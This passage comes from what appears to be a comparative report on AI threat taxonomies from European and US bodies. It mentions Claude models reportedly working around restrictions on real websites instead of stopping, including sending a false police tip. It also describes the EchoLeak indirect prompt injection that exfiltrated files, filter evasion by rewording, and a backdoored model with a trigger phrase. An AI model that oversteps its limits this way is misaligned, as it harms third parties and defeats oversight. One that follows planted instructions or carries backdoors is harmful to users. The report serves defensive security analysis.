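| Ordinary use | R1–R9 | 9 | Invented facts; biased answers; dependence on the supplier |
| Misuse | R10–R16 | 7 | Fake evidence; phishing emails; malware |
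| Poisoning attacks | R17–R21 | 5 | Tampering with training data or with a model's parameters |
| Privacy attacks | R22–R25 | 4 | Reconstructing training data; copying a model |
| Evasion attacks | R26–R28 | 3 | Prompt injection, direct and indirect |

The BSI distinguishes misuse of an AI system from an attack on it. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for an email in the style of a company's director, telling an employee to pay an invoice, and the chatbot writes it. The chatbot has worked normally and nobody has tampered with it, so the BSI calls this misuse and says that it is not an attack on AI in the sense of IT security. If the chatbot refuses and the fraudster rewords the request until it complies, the rewording is an evasion attack (R26), while the fraudulent email is still misuse (R11). NIST's fourth goal, misuse enablement, covers only the second case, because the fraudster had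 to get around a restriction.

The BSI uses "evasion" broadly to cover both direct and indirect prompt injection, as does its companion paper *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*. The BSI also applies the term to R27, in which someone posting hate speech changes the spelling just enough that an automatic filter misses it but people can still read it.

The main guide already describes many such methods. Attackers can add spaces, misspell words or write "$" for "S". They can also put an instruction on a T-shirt in a photograph or in a single frame of a video. If a model accepts both text and pictures, they can divide a harmful request between the two so that neither half looks suspicious. The BSI concludes that nobody can yet prevent such manipulation completely and reliably. It considers the danger greatest where a language model reads material from insecure sources, can access sensitive information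 and has a channel through which that information can leak. The chatbot that leaked salaries through a poisoned invoice met all three conditions.

For each countermeasure, the BSI states whether developers, operators or users should act, and a table matches the 20 countermeasures to the 28 risks. Some countermeasures are so broad that they apply to nearly every risk. Choosing the model and its operator carefully applies to 27 of them, and thorough testing applies to 25. The one risk that careful selection doesn't address is automation bias (R8), people's tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily. For that risk, the BSI suggests only better explanations of the model's output and better-informed users.

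The BSI also applied its own method when it used a language model to help translate the guide into English. It first considered two of the guide's risks. The guide was going to be public, so leaking confidential text was not a concern, but staff proofread the translation for invented or incorrect content.

The previous version, from April 2024, also had 28 risks, but in January 2025 the BSI merged several and added two. The new ones are the poisoning of a knowledge base, meaning the documents a model consults when it answers, and the poisoning of software that processes a user's input before it reaches the model. The BSI also renumbered the list, so a company that cites "R8" in an old risk analysis needs the BSI's conversion table.

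### ANSSI: three families, six scenarios, 35 recommendations

ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) is more about building a system than about classifying threats. It deals with language models that summarise documents, search them, chat or write program code. ANSSI treats such a system first as an ordinary business application, which needs the same basic protection as any other, and then adds three families of attack, which come from France's data protection authority:

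- *Manipulation* means sending malicious queries to a working system to make it give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop responding.
- *Infection* means tampering with the system during training, by altering the training data or inserting a backdoor.
- *Exfiltration* means stealing information from a working system, such as its training data, its users' data or the model's parameters.

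ANSSI organises the guide's six attack scenarios by where the attacker gets in. It doesn't assign them to the families, so the last column below gives the closest match.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker does | Closest family |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | Poisons the data so that a chosen query later sets off a malicious action | Infection |
| The development environment | Inserts a backdoor into the code or the model's parameters | Infection |
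| An outside testing service | Sends a false or malicious result just before the system goes live | None fits exactly |
| The working system's queries | Extracts sensitive data or causes a denial of service | Exfiltration or manipulation |
| An outside resource that the system consults | Returns malicious content, such as a link to a harmful website | Manipulation |
| A plug-in | Adds malicious commands to an action, such as code in an email | Manipulation |

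The third scenario does not fit clearly into any of the three families. Infection happens during training, and manipulation and exfiltration happen once the system is working, but this attack happens in between. The gap matters little because ANSSI has separate recommendations for the deployment phase, but it would matter more to someone using only the three families to classify incidents.

ANSSI makes 35 recommendations. Seventeen are general, four concern training, three deployment and five daily operation. The remaining six cover the generation of program code, services open to the public and the use of other companies' AI tools. Many are specific enough to check. For example, some model file formats can run hidden code when loaded, so ANSSI recommends the safetensors format and says that organisations should forbid pickle, which is riskier. ANSSI gives no table matching recommendations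 to attacks, so readers have to work out for themselves which ones protect against exfiltration. The numbering can also confuse readers, because the BSI's R9 is a risk, the decline of models trained on other models' output, while ANSSI's R9 is a recommendation not to let an AI system carry out critical actions automatically.

Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, ANSSI lists *traceability* as a fourth security need. A system is traceable if its operators can establish afterwards who did what and why the system responded as it did. Language models make this harder because an application often rewrites a user's question or adds documents to it before the model receives it. ANSSI therefore recommends recording both the original question and the text the model received. In the salary case, the first record would contain only an accountant's request for a summary, and the hidden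 instruction would appear only in the second.

Traceability differs from the other three needs in that it becomes useful only after another property has failed. Attackers rarely want to destroy it for its own sake, and a system can lack it for years without anybody noticing. This may be why ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, a short paper that defines the cybersecurity of AI, omits it.

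Under that definition, AI cybersecurity is the study of a system's vulnerabilities and their remedies, to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. The vulnerabilities can be in individual components, in the way they fit together or in the system's connections to the rest of an organisation's computers. The definition excludes unreliable results and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), which ANSSI assigns to *safety*, the category for harm that nobody intends.

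ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is less strict. The agency published this joint risk analysis in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, and agencies from 18 other countries signed it, including the BSI. The United States is not among the signatories. The three families reappear under names closer to NIST's: evasion, poisoning and extraction. The analysis then describes five risk scenarios:

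1. Attackers compromise the computers that host or manage the AI system.
2. They attack a supplier, such as the maintainers of a software library.
3. They use the AI system's connections to reach other systems, for instance through indirect prompt injection.
4. People and organisations fail. Staff rely too heavily on the system or use AI tools without approval, or the organisation becomes unable to work without AI.
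5. The AI system gives wrong answers because an attacker has poisoned its training data.

The fourth scenario needs no attacker. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into an unapproved chatbot probably only wants to save time. The fifth scenario's title refers to malfunctions, but its text describes an attack. The signatories therefore include one kind of harm without an attacker but leave out another, a model that gives wrong answers without being attacked. ANSSI's definition would exclude both unless they affected cybersecurity indirectly.

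### Does a threat need an attacker?

The largest difference in scope among the six publishers is whether a threat requires an attacker, and there are European and US-origin publishers on both sides. NIST's taxonomy and ANSSI's definition both require one, and ATLAS records what attackers do. ENISA, the BSI and OWASP also include harm without an attacker. OWASP does so most clearly in its entry on misinformation, a problem the BSI divides between poor output quality (R4) and automation bias (R8).

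One reason for including accidents is that they can cause the same harm as attacks. If a tired doctor mislabels hundreds of moles as harmless, the hospital's model may miss the same cancers as it would if a saboteur had changed the labels. An organisation deciding what to protect has to consider both, and if it uses two separate lists, it may overlook cases that don't clearly belong on either.

The same safeguards also tend to work, or fail, in both cases. A second doctor who checks a sample of the labels could catch both honest mistakes and sabotage. In the BSI's table, 18 of the 20 countermeasures apply to at least one risk of ordinary use and at least one attack. The exceptions are the detection of AI-generated content, which the BSI doesn't match to any attack, and protection against model theft, which it doesn't match to any risk of ordinary use.

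Two of the BSI's entries describe the same flaw with and without an attacker. Suppose an office assistant that can send email is summarising a safety manual that contains the sentence "Forward this notice to all staff." The writer meant this for human readers, but the model may treat it as a command and email the whole company. That is R3, an incorrect response to an input. If an attacker had planted the sentence, it would be R28, indirect prompt injection. The BSI matches 12 countermeasures to each risk, and 11 of them are the same. Some of the shared measures are so broad that the overlap exaggerates the similarity a little, but others are specific, such as restricting what the application may do and asking the user to confirm important actions.

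ANSSI's recommendations also cover accidents, even though its definition does not. The agency advises against letting AI systems carry out critical actions automatically, partly because models hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question. It also recommends having a way to work without the AI system if the model malfunctions. The joint analysis states that human approval helps with "both cyber risks and reliability issues".

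A classification that requires an attacker is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody may know at the start of an incident whether one is involved. ENISA notes that an attack, a crash or a lost network connection can corrupt the index a system uses to find its data, and the first symptoms could look the same. Investigators can't apply such a classification with confidence until the investigation is well advanced.

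Accidents can also create openings for attackers. ANSSI gives three examples. A model that sorts documents by sensitivity may label a secret file as harmless, leaving it with too little protection. A programming assistant may write code with a security flaw that someone later exploits. A model that writes firewall rules may make them too lax and let an intruder in. In each case the model fails without outside interference. ANSSI accepts that such failures can affect cybersecurity and says it will address only that aspect of them.

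The first argument against including accidents is that they can cause confusion. ENISA acknowledges that some of its threats repeat because they can happen both by accident and on purpose. Because 21 threats are in more than one category, an organisation that counted its incidents by ENISA category would get different totals depending on who sorted them. ENISA's wording adds to the confusion, since the entry "Compromise and limit AI results" is under malicious activity but begins with people who withhold data unintentionally.

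A threat list that doesn't require an attacker also has no clear limit on what it can include. ENISA lists dependence on a single supplier, while conceding that this may not be a cybersecurity threat. Another entry covers companies that don't understand what AI is or how to make a business of it. These are real problems, but a security team can't do much about them, and they lengthen the list for readers looking for information on poisoning.

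A more serious objection is that attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99 out of 100 harmful requests. That may be good enough for accidental requests, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the attacker could then reuse the successful wording. Similarly, a few random labelling errors among thousands of photographs may hardly affect a model, but an attacker would change the few labels that matter most. A safeguard that passes a test against ordinary mistakes may therefore give little protection against a determined attacker, and a list that groups attacks with accidents could hide this.

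ANSSI also argues that data quality and the accuracy of answers are business matters, which depend on what a system is for. A security agency has the competence to say how to protect a medical model from tampering, but not how often the model may misdiagnose moles.

The arguments for including accidents are stronger, at least for an organisation assessing its own risks. ENISA's list repeats threats because the agency made cause the main heading and had to enter the same threat under several causes. A list could instead have one entry for wrong labels and note that the cause may be an attacker, a mistake or a malfunction. The BSI comes close to this by listing R3 and R28 separately, with a cross-reference between them. Attackers do adapt, so organisations should test their safeguards against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary errors, and they can do that with a list that covers both.

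NIST has a better reason to require an attacker, because its taxonomy serves researchers who compare defences. For a security team with limited time, ANSSI's rule of including a malfunction only if it could weaken the organisation's security is a reasonable compromise. The team would list the lax firewall rule but not a chatbot's wrong answer about a customer's refund. The organisation would still have to make someone else responsible for wrong answers, or nobody would be looking for them.

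## The same incidents under each classification

### A crosswalk of twelve threats

Suppose a software company records its incidents by ATLAS technique, while a German authority that buys the company's chatbot assesses risks with the BSI guide. To report an incident to the authority, the company has to know which BSI risk corresponds to the technique and whether the two cover the same events. Security specialists call a table of such correspondences a *crosswalk*.

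Eight of the twelve rows in the crosswalk below cover attacks, from evasion to denial of service, and these terms keep their earlier meanings. The other four terms are defined here. A *compromised component* is an outside model, dataset or piece of software that someone tampered with before the organisation used it. An application has *excessive permissions* if it can reach or do more than its job requires. A *wrong answer* is a false answer that no attacker caused, and an *outage* is a loss of service that no attacker caused.

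Each cell has one of four ratings:

- *Same*: the list has an entry for the same events, whatever its name. Several entries that cover the row between them also count.
- *Broader*: the closest entry or heading covers the row and other things too.
- *Narrower*: the closest entry covers only part of the row.
- *Absent*: the list has no entry for it.

Only threats count as entries, not controls, because one control can help against many threats. A cell isn't rated "narrower" merely because the list is limited to generative AI, since most of the BSI, ANSSI and OWASP cells would then have that rating. The table uses ENISA's 2020 report, ANSSI's 2024 guide, NIST's March 2025 edition and OWASP's 2026 list for language models.

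| Threat | ENISA | BSI | ANSSI | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Same | Broader: evasion attacks | Broader: manipulation | Same | Same | Absent |
| Data poisoning | Same | Same | Broader: infection | Same | Same | Broader: data and model poisoning |
| Backdoor | Same | Broader: poisoning attacks | Same | Same | Same | Broader: data and model poisoning |
| Membership inference | Broader: elevation of privilege | Broader: privacy attacks | Broader: exfiltration | Same | Same | Broader: sensitive information disclosure |
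| Model extraction | Broader: model disclosure | Same | Broader: exfiltration | Same | Same | Broader: unbounded consumption |
| Direct prompt injection | Absent | Same | Broader: manipulation | Same | Same | Broader: prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Same | Broader: malicious outside content | Same | Same | Broader: prompt injection |
| Denial of service | Same | Absent | Broader: manipulation | Narrower: energy-latency attacks | Same | Broader: unbounded consumption |
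| Compromised component | Same | Narrower: poisoning attacks | Narrower: some attack scenarios | Same | Same | Broader: supply chain |
| Excessive permissions | Broader: misconfiguration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Same |
| Wrong answer | Narrower: causes such as weak labels | Same | Absent | Absent | Absent | Same |
| Outage | Same | Broader: dependence on the supplier | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

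Five of the twelve rows have an entry in all six lists: data poisoning, backdoors, membership inference, model extraction and compromised components. No row is rated "same" throughout. Four more rows have an entry in five lists. OWASP has no entry for evasion, the BSI has none for denial of service, and ENISA has none for either kind of prompt injection, which few people had heard of in 2020.

| Publisher | Same | Broader | Narrower | Absent |
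|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| BSI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ANSSI | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| NIST | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ATLAS | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| OWASP | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Every list covers nine or ten of the twelve rows, so the lists differ more in which rows they miss than in how many. ANSSI, NIST and ATLAS all lack excessive permissions, wrong answers and outages. All three concentrate on what an attacker does, and none of these rows describes an attack. A French agency therefore has the same gaps as two American organisations, while ENISA, the BSI and OWASP each cover at least two of the three rows.

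Some ratings are debatable. Misspelling a hateful post to get it past a language model that filters comments could count as prompt injection, because the text changes the model's behaviour. OWASP would then have a broader entry for evasion, and six rows would match across all the lists instead of five. Leaving out controls matters even more, especially for ANSSI, whose guide consists mostly of recommendations. ANSSI advises organisations to review the access rights of AI tools regularly (R35), test a system on real business tasks before deployment (R24) and plan for working without it (R15). If these counted, ANSSI would have no gaps.

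The choice of rows also favours NIST and ATLAS, which together have 17 of the 31 "same" ratings. Eight rows are attacks that researchers named, and NIST built its taxonomy from their papers. A crosswalk that began with the BSI's seven misuse risks, such as fake evidence and phishing emails, would make NIST look much less complete, because NIST counts misuse only when someone gets around a restriction.

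Converting incident records to a list with broader entries loses detail. Suppose a company has recorded 10 cases of model extraction and 30 of denial of service under ATLAS. Under OWASP, these become 40 cases of unbounded consumption, and nobody can recover the original split from that total. Because 22 of the 72 cells are "broader", a company that switches lists should keep its original incident descriptions.

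### Three cases through all six lists

A crosswalk compares entries one at a time, but a single incident can involve several of them, or none.

EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. An attacker could send someone an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the recipient later asked the assistant a work question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions and put text from the files into a web address. The recipient's software then loaded the address automatically, without a click, and this sent the text to the attacker.

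In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, without any outsider telling it to do so.

In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported a client's claim against an airline. ChatGPT invented several, and the lawyer cited them in a court filing. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

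| Publisher | Email leak | Website agent | Invented rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only |
| BSI | Cause | Effect only | Cause |
| ANSSI | Cause, in broad terms | No entry | No entry |
| NIST | Cause | No entry | No entry |
| ATLAS | Cause | No entry | No entry |
| OWASP | Cause | Cause | Cause |

The email leak is the easiest to classify. NIST would call it indirect prompt injection with a loss of privacy, and the BSI guide lists it as R28. It also meets all three conditions under which the BSI considers the danger greatest. ATLAS would record the injection and then the data theft, under the tactic Exfiltration. ANSSI's nearest scenario is an outside resource that returns malicious content. It fits only loosely, because ANSSI defines manipulation as sending malicious queries, and this attacker never queried the assistant. ENISA can record the data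 theft but has no entry for the method.

The incident falls under at least three OWASP entries. The attacker injected a prompt, the assistant disclosed sensitive information, and other software loaded a web address from the model's output without checking it, which is improper output handling. The output handling entry is useful because it points to a fix that doesn't depend on the model. If the software had refused to load unknown addresses, the files would have stayed inside the company even though the email had fooled the assistant.

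The website agent is much harder to classify. NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and ANSSI's definition all assume an attacker. A security team could still describe Claude's steps with ATLAS techniques, since getting around a control looks much the same whoever does it, but the entry would wrongly imply that there was an intruder. The BSI's closest risk is R3, an incorrect response to an input, which indicates that the model did something wrong but not why. ENISA's category of failures and malfunctions is even vaguer.

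ENISA's method also has difficulty here because it starts from what an organisation owns or depends on, and the websites belonged to other people. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic could have protected every asset on its list and still caused that harm.

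Two OWASP categories could apply. The agent list includes "rogue agents", which conceal their actions or pursue their own course. The language-model list includes "excessive agency", which fits better because Claude had enough freedom to act on sites where it should have stopped. The choice of category affects the remedy, since a developer can remove an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but changing what a model is inclined to do requires retraining, with less certain results.

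A separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises also casts doubt on the word "rogue". Anthropic calls its models' actions in those incidents misaligned, but found that the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout and never tried to hide evidence. By OWASP's description they weren't rogue agents, although their actions were offensive and risked real harm. An agent can evidently also be dangerous because it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, and none of the six publishers has an entry specifically for that.

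The lists differ on the invented rulings in the same way as in the "wrong answer" row. OWASP's misinformation entry covers the whole event, from the false answer to the person who acts on it. The BSI separates a poor answer (R4) from excessive trust in it (R8), which is helpful here because the remedies differ. A better model would invent fewer rulings, while a trained lawyer would look them up. ANSSI's guide has no threat entry for invented answers, although the joint risk analysis covers staff who rely too heavily on AI. ENISA can record the incident as a malfunction, but the causes it lists, such as bad labels in the training data, don't explain why a chatbot makes up a court case.

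OWASP is the only publisher that names a cause in all three cases, partly because its two lists have twenty entries of different kinds, so at least one is likely to fit any given incident. NIST's taxonomy describes the email leak more precisely than OWASP does, but it is not meant to cover the other two incidents.

### Published comparisons

The most detailed published comparison is Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), which a working group wrote with the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber. It describes the NIST, ATLAS, OWASP and ANSSI documents in turn, then combines them into a new taxonomy. An English version with fewer attack descriptions, *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), appeared a month earlier.

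The working group sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life when they happen, then by family, then by specific attack. Each attack it describes in full has a two-page sheet with the ATLAS technique numbers for the attacker's steps, scores for impact and ease, and the available remedies.

Hub France IA took its attacks from American lists and collected most of its preventive measures from ANSSI. It names NIST, ATLAS and two OWASP lists as the basis of its taxonomy. For prevention, it collected 35 measures from ANSSI's guide to generative AI, 43 from the joint risk analysis, 42 from ANSSI's general guide to computer security and 25 from ATLAS. ANSSI's publications thus supplied 120 of the 145 measures, or 83%, before the group removed duplicates. Without the general guide, which isn't about AI, they supplied 78 of 103, or 76%. As a French group, Hub France IA had good reason to use French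 sources, but it evidently found ANSSI more useful for preventive measures than for listing attacks.

The impact scores need more caution than the taxonomy because they depend on how the group recorded "no effect". The group rates an attack's effect on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), then averages the ratings, leaving out any property it marks "not applicable". For model extraction, only confidentiality counts, so the average is 3 and the impact is high. But a rating of 1 also means roughly "no effect". If the group had rated the other three properties 1, the average would have been (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, a medium impact.

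The group also applies its rounding rule unevenly. The English sheet on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be abusive, has ratings of 3 and 2, which average 2.5. The sheet on poisoned document stores has ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 3, which also average 2.5. Both should round up to high under the group's rule, but it rates the impact as medium for Tay and high for the document stores. The group does warn that its ratings are subjective and that readers should adapt them to their own organisation.

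Comparisons like this one also go out of date quickly. The English edition uses NIST's 2023 taxonomy. The French edition describes the 2025 taxonomy but still calls NIST's fourth goal by its old name, "abuse", and cites the 2023 text as a basis for the group's own categories. Both editions use OWASP's 2025 list for language models but omit its work on agents. They also include a 2023 OWASP draft on machine learning in general. Its first entry, "input manipulation", would fill OWASP's gap for evasion in the crosswalk above.

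Category names change even within this one project. The January edition calls attacks that deceive a finished model "evasion". Hub France IA's February edition uses ANSSI's term, "manipulation", for the same family and makes evasion one type of it. Both editions class overloading a model with requests as an "oracle" attack, a category for attacks meant to extract information from a model, although an attacker may overload a model only to shut down a service, without learning anything.

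All six publishers have an entry that covers model extraction, but Hub France IA knew of no such attack outside research when it wrote its sheet. A full row in a crosswalk means that all six publishers thought a threat worth listing, but it is poor evidence of how often the threat occurs.

The working group uses ENISA's 2020 report only as one of four models of an AI system's life cycle. It leaves out the report's 74 threats and does not cite the BSI's guide. Because it covers only deliberate attacks, it excludes design errors and bias, so most of the risks of ordinary use that the BSI lists would have been out of scope anyway.

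A second comparison starts from incidents and research papers instead of official lists. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, which records harm from AI, and 55 from research papers. They used a system built on a version of ChatGPT to extract attackers' methods, the weaknesses exploited and the stages targeted from more than 300 papers. They also searched 854 collections of machine learning code for known security flaws.

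Foundjem and colleagues report that ATLAS was missing several threats, including the theft of commercial language models through paid access and automated methods for getting past a model's restrictions. Whether these are missing depends on how finely one divides threats. ATLAS has a technique for extracting a model, AML.T0024.002, and Hub France IA uses it for this kind of theft from a language model. The new entries are probably more specific versions of techniques that ATLAS already had. They can be useful to someone who tests models, but they don't show that the taxonomy has a gap.

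The sources of the 93 threats also limit what the total means. Papers supplied 59% of them, so the collection has the same bias towards research as NIST's taxonomy. Foundjem and colleagues call the 26 from ATLAS real-world incidents, although several ATLAS case studies are demonstrations by researchers. In their summary of results, they also misclassify GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, a type of model used mainly for images. The error is a good reason to check individual entries before relying on them, though it doesn't invalidate the collection. None of the three sources is a list from ENISA, the BSI or ANSSI.

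The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include staff of Amazon, Cisco, Google and IBM. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) judges frameworks by how much they help the people who protect AI systems. Most of its verdicts, which are short and unscored, are that a framework describes the problem well but gives too little help with solving it. In CoSAI's view, organisations that follow NIST know their risks but struggle to reduce them, and ATLAS documents attacks effectively but lacks countermeasures. CoSAI considers OWASP's list for language models successful because it gives advice that developers can use at once, but also finds it narrow and poorly suited to the way large companies manage risk.

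CoSAI reviewed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its supplement on generative AI, which are guidance for organisations on managing risk. It gave no verdict on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, the document used in the crosswalk. Its review therefore includes only two of the six publishers' threat lists, ATLAS and OWASP's.

The criticism of ATLAS is too strong. Hub France IA took 25 protective measures from it, and MITRE has added more since. CoSAI compares ATLAS with D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences for ordinary computer networks, which does have more measures, and more specific ones. But a company that believed ATLAS had no countermeasures would miss useful advice. CoSAI also says ATLAS contains more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", but MITRE marks some techniques as having worked only in research.

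CoSAI is more convincing about the problems caused by having so many frameworks. It complains that security teams waste time reconciling terms such as NIST's "Model Security" and ATLAS's "ML Attack Staging" when they could be building defences, and it wants existing frameworks to converge before anyone writes more. These two terms are hard to reconcile partly because "Model Security" is a goal and "ML Attack Staging" is a step in an attack, so no crosswalk could make them equivalent.

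CoSAI does not discuss any European documents. It also excludes misinformation and hallucinations from its scope, so it does not cover the case of the lawyer with the invented rulings.

Some of the publishers have since begun working together on the overlap. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, describes a joint effort called MOSAIC, whose founding participants include SANS, NIST, OWASP and CoSAI. The chief of research at SANS says that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also took part in the forum. SANS does not name ENISA, the BSI or ANSSI among the founders. If MOSAIC produces a common vocabulary, the European agencies may have to choose between adopting terms that others agreed on and maintaining their own crosswalk.

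## Supply chain threats

The crosswalk has a row for compromised components, but "supply chain threat" can also mean a problem with the supplier. Whether European agencies stress the supply chain more than American ones depends largely on the meaning used.

### Three meanings of the term

A *tampered component* is one that an outsider has altered on its way from an honest supplier to the customer. For example, an attacker might steal a laboratory's password for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and replace one of the laboratory's models with a harmful copy. Customers can protect themselves by checking that they received what the laboratory released.

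An *untrustworthy supplier* causes the harm itself, through malice or carelessness. It might train a model to misbehave when the input contains a certain phrase, or use customers' confidential questions as training data. Checking the delivery for tampering doesn't help, because the customer receives exactly what the supplier released.

*Dependence* can be a problem even if the component is sound and the supplier is honest. Suppose a French hospital builds its admissions system on an American company's model. The company could double its price, withdraw the model, or obey a US government order to stop serving foreign customers. The hospital needs a second supplier or a way to admit patients without the model.

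| Publisher | Tampered component | Untrustworthy supplier | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Yes | Yes, such as a supplier that breaks its service agreement | Yes |
| BSI | Yes, under poisoning attacks | Through a control: careful choice of model and operator | Yes |
| ANSSI | Yes | Yes, a third party that trains a model to misbehave | Through a control: a way to work without AI |
| NIST | Yes, if the attack exploits machine learning | Yes, a maliciously designed model | No |
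| ATLAS | Yes | Yes, a malicious update from the publisher | No |
| OWASP | Yes | Yes, such as a change in the terms of use | In part: models that nobody maintains |

It can be hard to tell whether a supplier is untrustworthy or an outsider has tampered with its component. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes an attack in which someone publishes a sound component, waits until people use it, and then releases a malicious update. To a user, this may look the same as an outsider taking over an honest publisher's account. A rug pull works because organisations tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it.

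### What each publisher includes

NIST's supply chain category is the narrowest. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains and adds new dependencies on outside data, models and plug-ins. But they classify only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which leaves data poisoning and model poisoning. Their section on supply chains discusses both, but their index lists only model poisoning (NISTAML.051) under supply chain. An organisation that counted supply chain incidents by index number would therefore miss a poisoned dataset from an outside source.

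An attacker may need little access to tamper with a dataset. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put new content there. To protect users, the publisher can supply a *hash* for each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Users can then discard any item that doesn't match its hash.

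MITRE's *ATLAS* (July 2026 release) divides the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) into six sub-techniques: hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of ready-to-run software) and tools for AI agents. MITRE rates software, data, models and agent tools as realized, meaning that real attackers have used them. It rates container registries as demonstrated and hardware as only feasible.

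The software entry includes a method that exploits language models' mistakes. Programming assistants sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malware under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it on the assistant's advice.

OWASP's category is also broad, and some of it has little to do with attackers. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) includes unclear licences and models that are no longer maintained. In one scenario, a supplier changes its terms so that it can train on customers' data unless they opt out. Another scenario involves adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a large model without retraining all of it. A malicious adapter can compromise a sound model, so a developer who checks only the original model may miss the problem. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry also includes "artifact-trust failure",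 or misplaced trust in files such as models.

ENISA's 2020 list includes threats that come through data brokers, model providers and cloud providers. Its method suits these threats well because it counts the companies an organisation relies on as assets. A cloud provider can therefore appear both as a route for attack and as a service whose loss would harm the organisation.

The BSI has no separate group for supply chain threats. It lists tampered models and data under poisoning attacks, and dependence on a supplier under the risks of ordinary use. This is reasonable, since losing a supplier is not an attack, but readers looking for supply chain threats have to search both groups.

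ANSSI deals with the supply chain mostly through recommendations. Before training starts, an organisation should map the outside libraries, data sources and connected applications (R2). It should assess how far it can trust each library (R3) and each data source (R4), including test data. It should follow secure development practices throughout the project (R5) and use safe file formats for models (R6). R6 is easy to check because a file's format is usually obvious, but R3 and R4 are harder because ANSSI gives no scale for trust, so two organisations could rate the same library differently and both comply.

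### A malicious model file with a backdoor

Suppose an insurer downloads a free model that reads claims and marks each one "pay" or "investigate". The attacker who published it hid code in the model's pickle file that sends a developer's passwords to the attacker when the developer loads the file. The attacker also put a backdoor in the model's parameters, so that it marks any claim containing the phrase "blue garden gate" as "pay".

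A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved data, and those instructions can run other code. A safetensors file contains only the model's parameters and a description of how they are arranged. If the insurer follows R6 and refuses pickle files, any code hidden in them never runs.

Converting the model to safetensors doesn't affect the backdoor, because the conversion copies the model's parameters and the backdoor is in them. The converted model would treat every claim as before, including those that mention a blue garden gate.

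Conversion has its own risks. The hidden code may run when someone opens the pickle file to convert it, so the insurer should do this on an isolated computer. An online conversion service would be another supplier to trust, and OWASP cites work by the security company HiddenLayer showing that attackers could use such a service to put malicious code into models.

Testing the model on old claims probably won't reveal the backdoor either, since none is likely to mention a blue garden gate. OWASP describes a similar insurance case, in which an attacker tunes a model to score highly on published safety tests while still responding to chosen triggers. Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors survive both further training and extra safety training, so training the model on the insurer's own claims may not remove the backdoor.

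| Measure | Effect on the hidden code | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only safetensors files | Stops it | None |
| Scan the file for malicious code | May find it | None |
| Compare the file's hash with the publisher's | None, because the attacker published both | None, for the same reason |
| Train the model further on old claims | None | May weaken it, but it can survive |
| Have a person approve payments | None | Limits the damage if the person checks the claim |

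Human approval of critical actions can help even if nobody suspects a backdoor. ANSSI's rule against automatic critical actions (R9) gives banking transactions as an example. For models trained by outsiders, ANSSI also suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted part of the system and limiting what an attacker could achieve by controlling its answers. They also mention finding backdoors by studying a model's internal workings, or catching triggers while the model is running, but only as proposals.

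The six publishers would record this case differently. NIST would classify the backdoor as model poisoning and leave the hidden code to ordinary software security. In ATLAS, the model sub-technique (AML.T0010.003) covers both, because MITRE says attackers can compromise a model with traditional malware or methods specific to AI. If a security team recorded only this number, its record would not show which of the two it had found. The team should also record Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) for the code that runs when the developer loads the file.

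OWASP's supply chain entry also covers both problems, though the backdoor could equally go under data and model poisoning. ENISA's category of model backdoors and the BSI's category of poisoning attacks both cover the backdoor, but neither agency gives the file format as much prominence as ANSSI does. In ANSSI's nearest attack scenario, an intruder inserts a backdoor in the organisation's own development environment, whereas here the model already contained the backdoor when the insurer downloaded it. ANSSI's separate warning about models trained by third parties fits this case better.

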